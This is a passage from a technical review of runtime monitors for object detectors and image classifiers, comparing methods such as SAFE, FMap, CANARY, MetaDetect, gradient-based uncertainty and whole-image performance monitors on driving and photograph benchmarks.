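SAFE misses unknown objects that share features with known ones. In one photograph, the driving detector reported an aeroplane as a car and a truck, and SAFE accepted both boxes.

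### From Faster R-CNN to one-stage detectors

SAFE does not transfer directly to every YOLO model. In YOLOv3, for example, the backbone's residual connections only copy their input, so the layers that SAFE reads don't exist there. BAM is also difficult to apply to YOLO because it relies on the feature vector that Faster R-CNN computes for each region, whereas YOLO predicts from grid cells. BAM's designers suggest a separate monitor for every cell, which they call a brute-force solution.

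Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, cite an earlier study from their group in which monitors did substantially worse on YOLO than on Faster R-CNN. Their own measurements on YOLOv10 suggest that this depends on the monitor. The table compares them with the Faster R-CNN results above and with a result for energy from *VOS*. All are FPR95 values for VOC detectors on OpenImages:

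| Monitor | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 58.7% | 93.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.3% | 84.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 53.8% |

The experiments differ in their details, so the small gaps mean little, but energy clearly fails on YOLOv10, probably because YOLOv10 scores each class separately. For most boxes, one raw score therefore mostly determines the energy, and that score is the detector's confidence in another form. The largest raw score alone had an FPR95 of 92.2%, almost the same as energy. BAM, with 53.1%, worked about as well on YOLOv10 as the nearest neighbours.

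Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed a monitor for detectors of this kind. The grids for small, medium and large objects have different numbers of channels, and each box comes from only one grid. Their method, FMap, therefore keeps a separate record for every combination of class and grid:

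1. It runs the detector on the training images and keeps only correct detections.
2. It cuts out their features with RoIAlign, groups them into clusters and stores the average of each cluster.
3. For a new box, it measures the distance to the closest stored average for the reported class and grid.
4. It flags the box if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it has set on other known objects for that class and grid.

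Distances between feature vectors become less informative when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so FMap can first compress the features with a small model that learns to keep the known classes apart. Martinez-Seras and colleagues found that combining FMap with monitors based on the raw class scores worked better than using those monitors alone.

FMap can flag a horse only if the detector has already reported it as something. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold makes it report more unknown objects, but also make more errors on known ones. Martinez-Seras and colleagues therefore added a way to propose new boxes from the activations. This method merges the channels of the finest grid into one map, marks the areas with strong activation, and draws a box around each connected area.

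This produces too many boxes, so the method ranks them by their distances $d_c$ to the $C$ known classes. It divides each distance by the sum of all of them to get $d_c^*$ and computes the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{c=1}^{C} d_c^*\,\log_C d_c^*$$

It keeps the boxes with the lowest entropy. With two classes, distances of 1 and 4 give an entropy of 0.72, while distances of 4 and 4 give the maximum of 1. So the ranking favours areas that resemble some known classes more than others. This may exclude plain road, but also objects unlike anything in training. Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the distances, so 10 and 40 give 0.72 as well.

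### Known objects in the "unknown" test images

Most of the results above rest on photographs that Du and colleagues selected. Wu and colleagues checked the 1,852 OpenImages images with a detector for more than 500 classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 images, including cars in photographs that should have had none. These objects made up 12.75% of everything the VOC detector found in the collection and 13.77% of everything the BDD detector found.

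The mistake makes monitors look worse than they are. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes in the "unknown" images, and 13 of them are real cars. A monitor accepts 35 of the 87 unknown objects and 12 of the 13 cars. Its true FPR95 is 35/87, or 40%, but the benchmark counts all 47 accepted boxes as errors and reports 47%. When Wu and colleagues removed the faulty images, the measured FPR95 fell by 9.85 percentage points for VOC and 5.58 for BDD-100K.

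The correction also makes SAFE's best result harder to interpret. If 13.77% of the boxes contain known objects and a monitor accepts 95% of those, its measured FPR95 should be at least 13.1%, even if it rejects every unknown object. SAFE's was 14.0%, so either it rejected nearly all the unknown objects, or it also rejected many real cars because they appeared in an unfamiliar kind of photograph. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues used different detectors.

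A second flaw is that the images of known objects used to set the FPR95 threshold also contain unlabelled unknown things, such as camels. Suppose the monitor must accept 95 of 100 detections, and four of the 100 are camels reported as horses. If it correctly rejects the four camels, it can reject only one known object, so the threshold has to be looser than it would be without the camels. The monitor then accepts more unknown objects in the test.

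Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.52% of the BDD-100K test images and 8.69% of the VOC ones contain at least one unknown object. They did not measure how much these objects change the FPR95, because someone would have to check up to 200,000 detections.

When they also removed unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour monitor on YOLOv10 fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. The higher figure is more realistic because these objects still belong to known classes and a detector will encounter them in use.

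Wu and colleagues built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, using another detector to filter out known objects. One set contains objects that resemble the known classes. The other contains very different objects, as well as backgrounds with nothing recognisable in them.

### Teaching the detector to ignore look-alikes

With a corrected FPR95 of 40% or 50%, a monitor still accepts that share of the unknown objects the detector reports. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the detector as well. For each known class, they chose similar-looking categories outside the training classes and took about 2,000 images of them from a public collection. They then trained the finished detector for 20 more rounds on its original data and these look-alikes, counting every box on a look-alike as an error, so that the detector learned to treat them as background.

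The table shows the combined number of false detections in the two new collections. The filter is a nearest-neighbour monitor. RT-DETR is a fast transformer detector that uses object queries.

| Detector and known data | Original | Filter alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD-100K | 1,367 | 734 (−46%) | 218 (−84%) | 127 (−91%) |
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 (−55%) | 457 (−67%) | 194 (−86%) |
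| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 4,210 | 2,115 (−50%) | 636 (−85%) | 374 (−91%) |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 (−47%) | 1,797 (−48%) | 963 (−72%) |
| RT-DETR, BDD-100K | 4,365 | 2,660 (−39%) | 1,393 (−68%) | 765 (−82%) |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 (−32%) | 1,930 (−51%) | 856 (−78%) |

Most of the 91% reduction that Wu and colleagues emphasise for YOLOv10 on BDD-100K comes from fine-tuning. But the filter removed 46% of the original detector's errors and 42% of those left after fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to catch largely different errors. The filter also removed similar shares of errors for YOLOv10 and Faster R-CNN, which is further evidence that nearest-neighbour distances work on both designs.

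Fine-tuning lowered the YOLO detector's average precision on known objects by about one point. The filter's threshold accepts 95% of known objects and discards the other 5%, a loss that these counts don't include. Fine-tuning isn't possible if engineers aren't allowed to change the detector, for instance because it already has safety approval.

When engineers know which unknown object causes false detections, fine-tuning on a few examples can remove many of them. Detectors trained on BDD-100K often reported horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 horse images reduced these errors from over 1,000 to roughly 300 on about 900 other horse images. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a related approach that uses artificial unknown objects in training for street scenes.

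Some errors remain after both fine-tuning and filtering. The VOC detector still reported a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, an offshore drilling platform as a boat, and a bear sculpture in clothes as a person. To find the cause of such errors, Wu and colleagues mapped where the features of the original YOLO detector were most active. In many false "bird" detections, the strongest activity was on the surrounding trees. If the features of real birds in training also include trees, the features of a false "bird" among trees will be close to them, and a distance monitor will tend to accept the detection.

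*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, a 2026 conference paper, uses an outside model instead of the detector's internal values. The method cuts the detected object out of the image and uses an image generator to replace it with a new object of the reported class. If the detector mislabels a moth as an umbrella, the generator produces an umbrella, which looks very different from the moth. The paper reports better results than existing methods, but generating a picture for every box takes far more computation than measuring a distance.

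### Noise and ordinary background

The most direct evidence on sensor noise is still the PolyYolo experiment, which tested whole images rather than boxes. The AUROC and FPR95 values above for SAFE concern unknown objects, not noise. SAFE's small network is trained to treat boxes around real, known objects in disturbed images as abnormal. It might therefore flag correctly detected cars at night, when camera noise is strong.

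Several tests include ordinary background, but they don't give separate results for it. In the photographs Du and colleagues selected, a "bird" box on empty grass counts the same as one on a monkey. Wu and colleagues' new collections also mix empty scenes with unknown objects. Nakaya and colleagues' estimators, which learned from labelled errors, remain the clearer evidence that internal features help against background errors.

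A simple rule can also remove false detections of ordinary background without an internal monitor. Faster R-CNN computes a background probability for every region, but the standard software ignores this probability when choosing which boxes to report. If a region gets 0.55 for background and 0.40 for "car", the detector can still report a car. Wu and colleagues instead dropped every box for which background had the highest probability. On ordinary BDD-100K images, precision rose from 61% to 76%, while the share of real objects found fell from 72% to 64%. Most of the dropped boxes were false detections, but some were real objects, typically small or partly hidden ones.

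## Can they show that a known object has been given the wrong class?

A monitor that looks for unusual values can miss a truck reported as a car, because trucks share wheels, windows and paint with cars.

Suppose a detector knows only cars and trucks and describes each box by two numbers. The first averages 0 for cars and 4 for trucks. The second averages 0 for both, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and cars and trucks are equally common. The best possible confidence in "car" then depends only on the first number, $x$:

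$$p(\text{car})=\frac{1}{1+e^{4x-8}}$$

Here are four objects that this detector would report as cars:

| Object | Values | Distance from car average | Confidence in "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.5, 1 | 1.1 | 0.998 |
| Truck near the border | 1.8, 0 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| Truck that looks like a car | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Horse | 0, 5 | 5.0 | 0.9997 |

The distance shows that the horse has been misclassified, although the detector labels it a car with a very high confidence score. It does not reveal the error for the truck near the border, because about a fifth of all cars lie further than 1.8 from the car average, but that truck's confidence score is low. Neither signal reveals the error for the other truck, which is closer to the car average than the ordinary car is.

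Trucks like that one are rare in this example. About 2.3% of trucks have a first value below 2 and are reported as cars. Of those, 94% have a value between 1 and 2, where the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.5. Most class confusions therefore happen near the border, where the score is already lower than usual, so an internal signal has to add information beyond the score.

### Distance against the softmax score

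Image classifiers are a good place to test this, because they have no boxes to misplace. Every error on a familiar kind of image is a class confusion. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared a dozen confidence measures on six image collections. For vision transformers, they included the Mahalanobis distance. These are the AUROC values for finding misclassified images of the familiar kind:

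| Images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet photographs in broad categories | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Tissue samples | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| House numbers | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The softmax score was better on all six. The distance was better in most of the tests with new classes. For example, when the house-number classifier was given digits that the researchers had left out of its training, the distance reached 0.97 and the softmax score 0.94. The example of the horse and the truck near the border shows the same pattern.

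Rounding can hide this result. Computers usually store a softmax score as a 32-bit number, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1, so many very confident predictions round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the softmax AUROC on the 10-class photographs from 0.95 to 0.86, which would have made the Mahalanobis distance appear better there. They used 64-bit numbers for their comparison. A study that reports a weak softmax baseline for a vision transformer may have this rounding problem.

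ConfidNet, the second network that learns to estimate confidence, had uneven results in their tests. It raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.96 on a convolutional network for tissue samples, but reached only 0.71 on camera-trap animals, where the softmax score reached 0.89.

AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore prefer the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. On the 100-class photographs, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.889, against 0.875 for a method that averages the softmax scores of 50 runs with random units switched off. But the second method's classifier was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%), and its average error rate among accepted predictions was lower (6.7% against 7.3%).

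### Why distances add so little

A more recent comparison covers many more methods. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested the softmax score and 19 other measures on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The test images still showed known classes, but they were corrupted, unusually hard or artistic renditions. Here are average AUROC values over 77 test sets for three networks:

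| Measure | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| ReAct (caps extreme activations) | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.664 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance at identifying misclassified images, which tended to look more normal by this measure than correctly classified ones. The nearest-neighbour distance, which did well at identifying unknown objects in detectors, was close to chance on two of the three networks.

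TrustScore came closest to the softmax score among the measures that use features alone. It compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. In the car and truck example, the truck near the border is 1.8 from the car average and 2.2 from the truck average. These distances are much more similar than the ordinary car's, which are 1.1 and 3.6. Comparing the predicted class with another class is useful, but the softmax score already does this.

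Shin and Kim measured this overlap by comparing distances to the training images as a whole with distances to images of the predicted class only. Used alone, the distances to the predicted class had an AUROC about 5.6 percentage points higher. When each distance was combined with the softmax score, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Shin and Kim explain that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the last layer uses, so a distance over all features mostly measures what the softmax score already contains.

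Their own method, CANARY, removes those directions before it measures anything. It takes the features from the second-to-last layer, discards the 512 directions in which they vary most, and finds the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. For ViT-B/16, 256 of 768 directions remain. CANARY then converts the distance and the softmax score into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

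$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

An image with a lower $S$ is more suspect. For example, when $w$ is 0.9, an image with a softmax percentile of 0.15 and an ordinary distance percentile of 0.5 gets an $S$ of −1.78. A second image has a higher softmax percentile, 0.20, but it is more suspect, with an $S$ of −1.91, because only 1% of correct images are as far from their class.

CANARY matched or beat the softmax score in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test set. The gains in AUROC were small, at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 for the three networks in the table, but they were larger where the softmax score was weaker. The best weight for the softmax score was between 0.70 and 0.95. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that is typical of the wrong class in every direction, like the truck at 0.8.

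*ShiftGuard* (2026) also combines these signals, fitting a logistic regression to the softmax score, the entropy of all the class probabilities, and the distance from the centre of the predicted class. The weights were 0.59 for distance and 1.56 for entropy. The positive weight for distance means that, of two images with the same softmax score and entropy, the one further from the centre of its predicted class is more likely to be misclassified. The weights don't measure how much the distance improves the ranking, and the softmax score and entropy overlap so much that their separate weights mean little.

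*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reviews earlier comparisons and reports that elaborate measures rarely beat simple ones at finding misclassifications. On medical images taken under changed conditions, no measure was always best.

### Correcting the score with a second model

Since the softmax score is hard to replace, another approach keeps it and learns where it is misleading. RED, from *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020), does this for classifiers with a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

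RED gives each correct training prediction a target of 1 and each wrong one a target of 0, then subtracts the softmax score from the target. The difference is +0.1 for a correct prediction with a score of 0.9 and −0.9 for a wrong one with the same score. The Gaussian process learns to predict these differences. If it predicts −0.3 for a new image with a score of 0.9, the corrected score is 0.6. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

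RED judges similarity by the network's input and output, so its corrections do not depend on hidden layers. Its uncertainty estimate is still useful for class confusion because it can show that a correction is unreliable when few training cases resemble the new image.

### Overlapping candidate boxes

A detector gives more information than a classifier because it usually produces several candidate boxes for one object before non-maximum suppression deletes the duplicates. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) uses statistics of these candidates to judge the box that remains. If three candidates put the left edge of a car at pixels 100, 101 and 103, their agreement supports the box. If they put it at 80, 100 and 125, the detector may have found no clear object, or only part of one.

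MetaDetect collects such spreads together with the box's position and scores. A later implementation uses 46 values plus one for each class, or 126 for the 80 classes of COCO. A small model learns from labelled images to predict whether each box is correct, and another learns to predict the box's IoU with the real object. MetaDetect does not require retraining the detector and does not use the detector's hidden layers.

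The positions of the candidate boxes are probably a weak signal of class confusion. A truck has clear edges whatever class the detector assigns it, so several well-aligned boxes around it can all have the label "car". The class scores among MetaDetect's values are more likely to help.

### Treating the prediction as the truth

Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues extract a signal from the network's layers in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. In training, a detector compares its output with the true label and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change needed in every weight. A running detector has no true label, so the method uses the reported box as if it were one. The weights need little change if the network's output already fits this label well, and more if the output was ambiguous.

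A detector's training error normally depends on all the boxes in an image. With only one reported car as the label, the gradient would push the network to forget every other correctly detected object. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore keep only the candidate boxes that have the same class as the reported box, a sufficient score and an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. For the reported box $\hat y_j$, the gradient is:

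$$g_j=\nabla_w L\left(\text{cand}[\hat y_j],\,\bar y_j\right)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the training error, $\text{cand}[\hat y_j]$ for the remaining candidates and $\bar y_j$ for the reported box, used as a label.

In the last layer of a YOLO detector, the gradient of the class error for one candidate with respect to each weight is the class score minus the label, multiplied by the activation that the weight receives. Suppose the score for "car" is 0.9 and the label is 1, a difference of −0.1, and two channels have activations of 3 and 4. The gradients for their weights are −0.3 and −0.4, which together have a length of 0.5. With activations of 0.6 and 0.8, the same score would give a length of 0.1. The gradient therefore contains information about the strength of the activations that the score alone does not.

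The gradient method also has the score's main weakness. Suppose the detector gives a truck a score of 0.99 for "car" and 0.01 for "truck". A monitor doesn't have the correct label, so it computes the gradient against the predicted label, "car". Both scores are off by only 0.01 from that label, so the gradient is tiny, although they are off by 0.99 from the correct one. Riedlinger and colleagues note that these gradients are small whenever the network strongly prefers one class, so a confident misclassification can look as safe as a correct answer.

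They computed gradients separately for the errors in position, class and, where the detector has one, objectness. The layers were all close to the output:

| Detector | Layers used | Gradients per box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | last two of the head that produced the box | 6 |
| Faster R-CNN | last two of the second stage, last two of the proposal network | 8 |
| RetinaNet (one-stage) | last two for position, last two for class | 4 |
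| Cascade R-CNN (refines boxes in three stages) | last two of each stage, last two of the proposal network | 16 |

Each gradient covers many weights, so the method reduces it to six numbers: its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and two measures of length. For YOLOv3 this gives 36 numbers per box. A set of 30 small decision trees then learns from labelled boxes which combinations of these numbers accompany false detections.

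### How much the gradients add

Riedlinger and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL VOC, COCO and KITTI. *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* includes a useful control. It is a checker that learns from everything the detector outputs for a box (position, objectness and all class scores) but uses no internal values. The table gives AUROC and average precision for YOLOv3. Average precision here measures only the ranking of the detected boxes, so missed objects don't lower it.

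| Signal | PASCAL VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness score | 0.907, 69.6 | 0.830, 62.3 | 0.965, 96.9 |
| All outputs | 0.958, 78.8 | 0.863, 67.5 | 0.984, 98.2 |
| MetaDetect | 0.958, 78.6 | 0.862, 67.4 | 0.982, 98.1 |
| Gradients | 0.958, 78.6 | 0.869, 67.0 | 0.980, 97.8 |
| Gradients and all outputs | 0.965, 81.2 | 0.875, 69.1 | 0.986, 98.5 |

A checker trained on gradients clearly beats the objectness score, but so does one trained on the outputs alone. Adding gradients to the outputs raises the AUROC by only 0.007, 0.012 and 0.002, and average precision by 2.4, 1.6 and 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over the detector's own score comes from training a checker on labelled boxes, and less from the internal signal. YOLOv3's objectness is an especially weak baseline for class confusion because it contains no information about the class.

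The other detectors use their highest class probability as the score. On COCO, the results were:

| Detector | Score | MetaDetect | Gradients | MetaDetect and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.830, 62.3 | 0.862, 67.4 | 0.869, 67.0 | 0.875, 69.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.838, 64.1 | 0.913, 64.7 | 0.914, 63.3 | 0.923, 65.7 |
| RetinaNet | 0.850, 68.6 | 0.851, 68.3 | 0.856, 67.9 | 0.872, 70.2 |
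| Cascade R-CNN | 0.941, 81.4 | 0.941, 81.6 | 0.940, 79.2 | 0.948, 82.5 |

Gradients alone had a lower average precision than the plain score for every detector except YOLOv3. Combining the two gave the best result in every row, but it improved the AUROC by less than 0.01 for Cascade R-CNN, the strongest of the four detectors. Similarly, CANARY adds least to classifiers whose softmax score is already good.

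Layers further from the output added little. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, gradients from the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.980, and gradients from the last five layers gave 0.982. Using only the last layer also saves time. On the graphics card that Riedlinger and colleagues used, the detector processed 43 images per second without computing gradients and 35 when it computed those of its last layer. An ensemble of five separately trained detectors, which estimates uncertainty from their disagreement, processed 9.

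These figures include many boxes that a detector in normal use would discard because they fall below the usual confidence threshold. The tests kept boxes with scores down to 0.0001 on PASCAL VOC and KITTI, and 0.01 on COCO, or about 150 boxes per image. For YOLOv3, only about 9% of the boxes were correct on PASCAL VOC, 14% on COCO and 32% on KITTI. A high AUROC can therefore come largely from ranking very doubtful boxes.

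The results for pedestrians on KITTI are closer to practical use. The test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. At thresholds that missed about 100 of them, MetaDetect and gradients each gave almost 100 fewer false pedestrian detections than the score. Combining both with two methods that run several versions of the network gave about 250 fewer. This is a real gain for one important class, but the false detections could have included lamp posts and shadows as well as cyclists reported as pedestrians.

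### What the pooled figures leave open

All of these detector tests group class confusions, background errors and badly placed boxes together as false boxes, so the results do not show how well a checker finds any one type of error.

The pooled AUROC is an average of the values for the separate error types, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose 95% of the false boxes are background errors, duplicates or badly placed boxes, and a checker separates them from correct boxes with an AUROC of 0.99. The other 5% are class confusions, which it can't separate at all, so their AUROC is 0.5. The pooled value is:

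0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.966

That is about as good as the combination of gradients and outputs on PASCAL VOC. We therefore can't tell from Riedlinger and colleagues' results whether there is a useful signal for class confusion.

Nakaya and colleagues examined the types of error separately. Internal features helped with pure class confusions in only 2 of 16 conditions, but they helped in 12 when the box had both a wrong class and a poor position. The extra information in the features was probably mostly about position, so it would not help with a perfectly placed box around a truck labelled "car".

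The way the estimator works may have contributed. It describes each error type by a bell-shaped cloud of feature values. Background errors might share some features whatever the detector calls them, but a truck reported as a car has little in common with a cat reported as a dog. With 80 classes there are 6,320 possible confusions of one class with another. The estimator can fit a separate cloud for each reported class, but it gives that cloud a weight that depends on the number of examples $n$:

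$$\lambda=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 20, 50 or 100. With five false "car" boxes to learn from and $\kappa = 20$, the cloud for cars gets a weight of only 0.2, and 0.8 goes to a cloud that mixes the confusions of all classes. The cloud for cars would also mix trucks, buses and anything else that the detector reported as a car.

The detector was also weak. Nakaya and colleagues were studying which images to label next, so they trained a small YOLOv8 model on at most a quarter of the available images. Its average precision, on the strict COCO measure, was about 11 to 14 at the start. Such a detector may confuse classes because it hasn't learned the features that separate them, and then its internal values can't reveal the mistake. A fully trained detector might have learned those features and still choose the wrong class in a difficult case, so its internal values could be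 more useful.

The result also doesn't rule out finding class confusions. It compares internal features with a checker that already has all the class scores, and those scores alone can make a box suspect, as when "car" gets 0.50 and "truck" gets 0.45. A harder test would compare internal signals with the full set of class scores only on confusions that a well-trained detector reports with high confidence.

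## Can a monitor tell when a whole image has been misread?

Monitors that evaluate single boxes can't detect missed objects. Others evaluate the whole image, using a second, smaller network to predict from the detector's activations whether the detector has done badly on that image.

To train such a monitor, engineers freeze the detector and run it on labelled images from outside its training set. They compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones and mark each image as "error" or "no error". The monitor then learns to predict this mark from the detector's activations. Training doesn't teach it to detect mistakes that the engineers didn't count as errors, so the definition of an error matters at least as much as the choice of layers.

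### Predicting average precision

Rahman and colleagues marked an image as an error if the detector's mean average precision on it fell below a threshold. This measure is the average precision of each class, averaged over the classes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares their three filter statistics with other signals. It gives AUROC values for Faster R-CNN with a smaller and a larger backbone, when the training and test images come from the same dataset:

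| Signal | KITTI, smaller | KITTI, larger | BDD-100K, smaller | BDD-100K, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence score of the boxes | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Number of boxes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Features of a separate image classifier | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Last layer: mean, maximum, standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Rahman and colleagues expected crowded images to be difficult, so they treated a high number of boxes as suspect. But on KITTI, images with fewer boxes were more difficult. Treating a low number as suspect would have given AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89, and the 0.89 is higher than the AUROC of the internal statistics.

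The separate classifier was trained to classify objects in ordinary photographs and had no access to the detector, yet a monitor trained on its features came fairly close to one trained on the detector's own activations. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how difficult the image is rather than what went wrong inside the detector. The detector's activations had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar data. With the larger backbone, KITTI for training and BDD-100K for testing, the monitor using the detector's activations scored 0.83, and the one using the classifier's features scored 0.58.

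Average precision does take false detections into account, but less than one might expect. Take an image with four cars and no pedestrians, and an error threshold of 0.5:

| Detector's output | Mean average precision | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All four cars | 1.00 | no error |
| All four cars, and a false car with a lower score | 1.00 | no error |
| All four cars, and a false car with a higher score | 0.80 | no error |
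| All four cars, and a false pedestrian | 1.00 | no error |
| Only one of the four cars | 0.25 | error |

A false car lowers the image's score only if it outranks real ones, and five false cars would have to top the ranking to push this image below the threshold. The false pedestrian has no effect, because the standard COCO procedure, which Rahman and colleagues follow, leaves out any class with no labelled object. A monitor trained on these marks will mostly learn to predict missed objects.

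Average precision can also jump from one video frame to the next after a tiny change of view. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, therefore predict it for ten consecutive frames together. Their monitor takes all the convolutional layers of the backbone as input. It averages each layer over its channels to get one map per layer, then stacks the maps from the ten frames. It processes the layers from first to last, merging each layer's maps with the result so far. This keeps the positions of the activations, which the earlier statistics discarded, but no longer separates the filters, as those statistics did.

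The detector, the monitor and the test each used a different part of three driving datasets, so neither network had trained on images like those in the test. With an error threshold of 0.4, the monitor's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.93 for Faster R-CNN and 0.86 to 0.92 for RetinaNet. Monitors that read only the last layer reached 0.56 to 0.75.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one test, the monitor caught 95% of the bad sequences and raised false alarms on 6.4% of the good ones. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.936 × 0.95 = 0.889, but the reported value is 0.873. The advantage over the last layer is much larger than this discrepancy.

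### Pruning the last layer

In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues tried to remove misleading detail from the activations before passing them to the second network. They set the weakest activations in the last layer of the backbone to zero and left the rest unchanged. The second network is convolutional and takes the pruned maps as input, so it can use the positions of strong activations as well as their magnitudes.

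The tests used FCOS, a one-stage detector, and an image counted as an error if its mean average precision was below 0.5. On BDD-100K, pruning 75% of the activations raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.810 and lowered the share of undetected errors from 24% to 11%. The drop to 11% may mostly reflect where the alarm threshold happened to fall, because with 70% or 80% pruned, the monitor still missed 23% or 24% of the errors, although the AUROC hardly changed.

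Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with two more detectors and rebuilt the older monitors for the same tests. These are the AUROC values:

| Detector and data | Mean, maximum, standard deviation | Unpruned maps | Pruned maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, BDD-100K | 0.837 | 0.779 | 0.810 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 0.825 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
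| YOLOv8, BDD-100K | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| FCOS, KITTI | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| YOLOv8, KITTI | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.920 |

Pruning helped in every row, but the pruned maps beat the simple statistics in only three of the six. The maps took 75 milliseconds per image to prepare, compared with 8 for the statistics. That is longer than the 50 milliseconds available for each image from a camera that takes 20 per second.

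All the monitors did badly when the dataset changed. When trained on BDD-100K and tested on KITTI, or the reverse, the monitors that used the statistics had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.67, and those that used the pruned maps had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.64. Several monitors flagged either nearly every image or hardly any.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a single-frame version of Rahman and colleagues' multi-layer monitor. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.76 for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, well below that of the simple statistics. Much of the original monitor's success may therefore have come from combining ten frames, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

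The definition of an error affected the results more than the choice of method did. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, the AUROC of the pruned maps fell from 0.95 with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.64 with a threshold of 0.7. A high threshold also marks images as errors because of small or distant objects, which barely affect the activations.

### Counting every missed object

An average over classes can hide a dangerous mistake. In one KITTI scene that Yatbaz and colleagues show, the detector missed a cyclist, but the image still counted as correct. Later studies therefore mark an image as an error if the detector misses even one object.

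*Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to PointPillars and CenterPoint, two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes from lidar data. An object counts as missed if no box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.7. The AUROC reached 0.84 for PointPillars on KITTI and 0.93 for CenterPoint on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore.

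The rule is so strict that most scenes fail it. With the same detectors and overlap, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) found at least one missed object in 98% of nuScenes scenes and 63% of KITTI scenes. The scenes without an error are probably those with hardly any objects to miss, so a monitor could get a high AUROC just by recognising nearly empty streets.

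They then counted only objects inside an ellipse around the car, 50 metres long and 20 metres wide, to focus on the errors that matter. The share of scenes with an error fell to 75% on nuScenes and 33% on KITTI. The monitor worked better on nuScenes when given only the lidar points inside the ellipse (0.81, compared with 0.77 for all points), but better on KITTI when given all the points (0.83, compared with 0.74).

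*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) narrows the definition further. Its monitor for CenterPoint covers only road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counts as missed if the detector places no object of the right class within 3 metres of it. Only 15% of the nuScenes test frames contain such an error.

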